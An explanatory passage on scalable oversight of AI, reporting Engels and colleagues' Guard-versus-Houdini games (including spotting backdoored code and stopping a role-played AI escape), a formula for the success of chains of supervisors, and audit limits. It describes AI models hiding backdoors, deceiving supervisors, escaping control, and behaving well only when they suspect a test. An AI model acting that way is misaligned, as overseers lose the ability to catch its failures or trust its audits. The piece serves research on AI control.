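| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | Guards improve faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true side | Guards improve, Houdinis don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Houdinis improve faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Guards improve, Houdinis barely do | 9.4% |

The estimates generally fall as the gap grows, though for debate they level off at about 50%. Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time, while a player who acted at random in the other games would almost never win.

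The direction of these results is more convincing than the exact numbers. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won barely half their games against the weakest Guards, so an estimate of 10% success for the Guard goes well beyond what Engels and colleagues observed. More capable models had an advantage because they were more likely to write a working backdoor, not because they hid it better. That advantage should disappear once every model can write a working backdoor, but the estimate assumes that skill never levels off. The models were also deceptive only because the researchers had told them to be.

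### Do mistakes travel up the chain?

One response to a large gap is to cross it in small steps. People supervise a model slightly more capable than themselves, that model helps to supervise a better one, and so on. But every step has to work, and if each independently has a 95% chance of success, ten steps have only about a 60% chance of all succeeding. If the first supervisor misses a serious flaw, the flawed model becomes the next supervisor and may approve others like itself, while the people at the start of the chain would see only approvals.

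Engels and colleagues' answer is that smaller steps are also easier. If a Guard's skill and a Houdini's skill both rise point for point with general ability, their formula for a chain of n steps becomes

success = [1 / (1 + 10^((gap/n − lead) / 400))]ⁿ

The gap is the difference in general ability that the whole chain has to cross, which is 800 points in the table. The lead is how far a Guard's rating exceeds that of an equally capable Houdini.

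| Steps | Success at each step, lead of 600 | Success of the whole chain, lead of 600 | Success of the whole chain, no lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 91% | 68% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 95% | 61% | Under 0.01% |

When supervisors have a natural advantage, a chain can almost triple the chance of success, although too many steps reduce it again. Without that advantage, a chain lowers the chance of success. Developers would therefore do better to look for forms of supervision that favour the supervisor than to add more levels. Even in the best case in the table, supervision fails about a third of the time, far more often than people would accept from aircraft or nuclear reactors.

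The formula may be too pessimistic, because it treats every mistake as final. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the steps could depend on each other, so that errors either build up or fade. If separate audits caught 80% of failures before a flawed model could supervise anything, the success rate would rise from 91% to 98% at each of the four steps, and from 68% to 93% for the whole chain. But someone has to carry out those audits, and the work near the top of the chain is the hardest for people to judge. Recchia and colleagues call this a dependency trap, because people want AI to help where human judgment is unreliable but need human judgment to know whether the AI is reliable.

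Another answer is to avoid the chain of supervisors, so that one supervisor's mistake can't corrupt the next. In debate and in Guan and colleagues' method, a person supervises the strongest model directly and has to settle only a few small questions. But these methods rely on stable arguments, robust conclusions or an honest debater, and nobody has shown how many important tasks meet those conditions.

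Developers can also test supervisors at every level on problems with known answers, or plant flaws and count how many the supervisors find. This works only if models behave the same way during tests as they do otherwise. By late 2026, leading models were increasingly able to recognise tests, and peralice's post on Fable 5.2 describes a sharp rise in this awareness. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could pass every audit in the chain, and its supervisors would have no record of the failures they missed.
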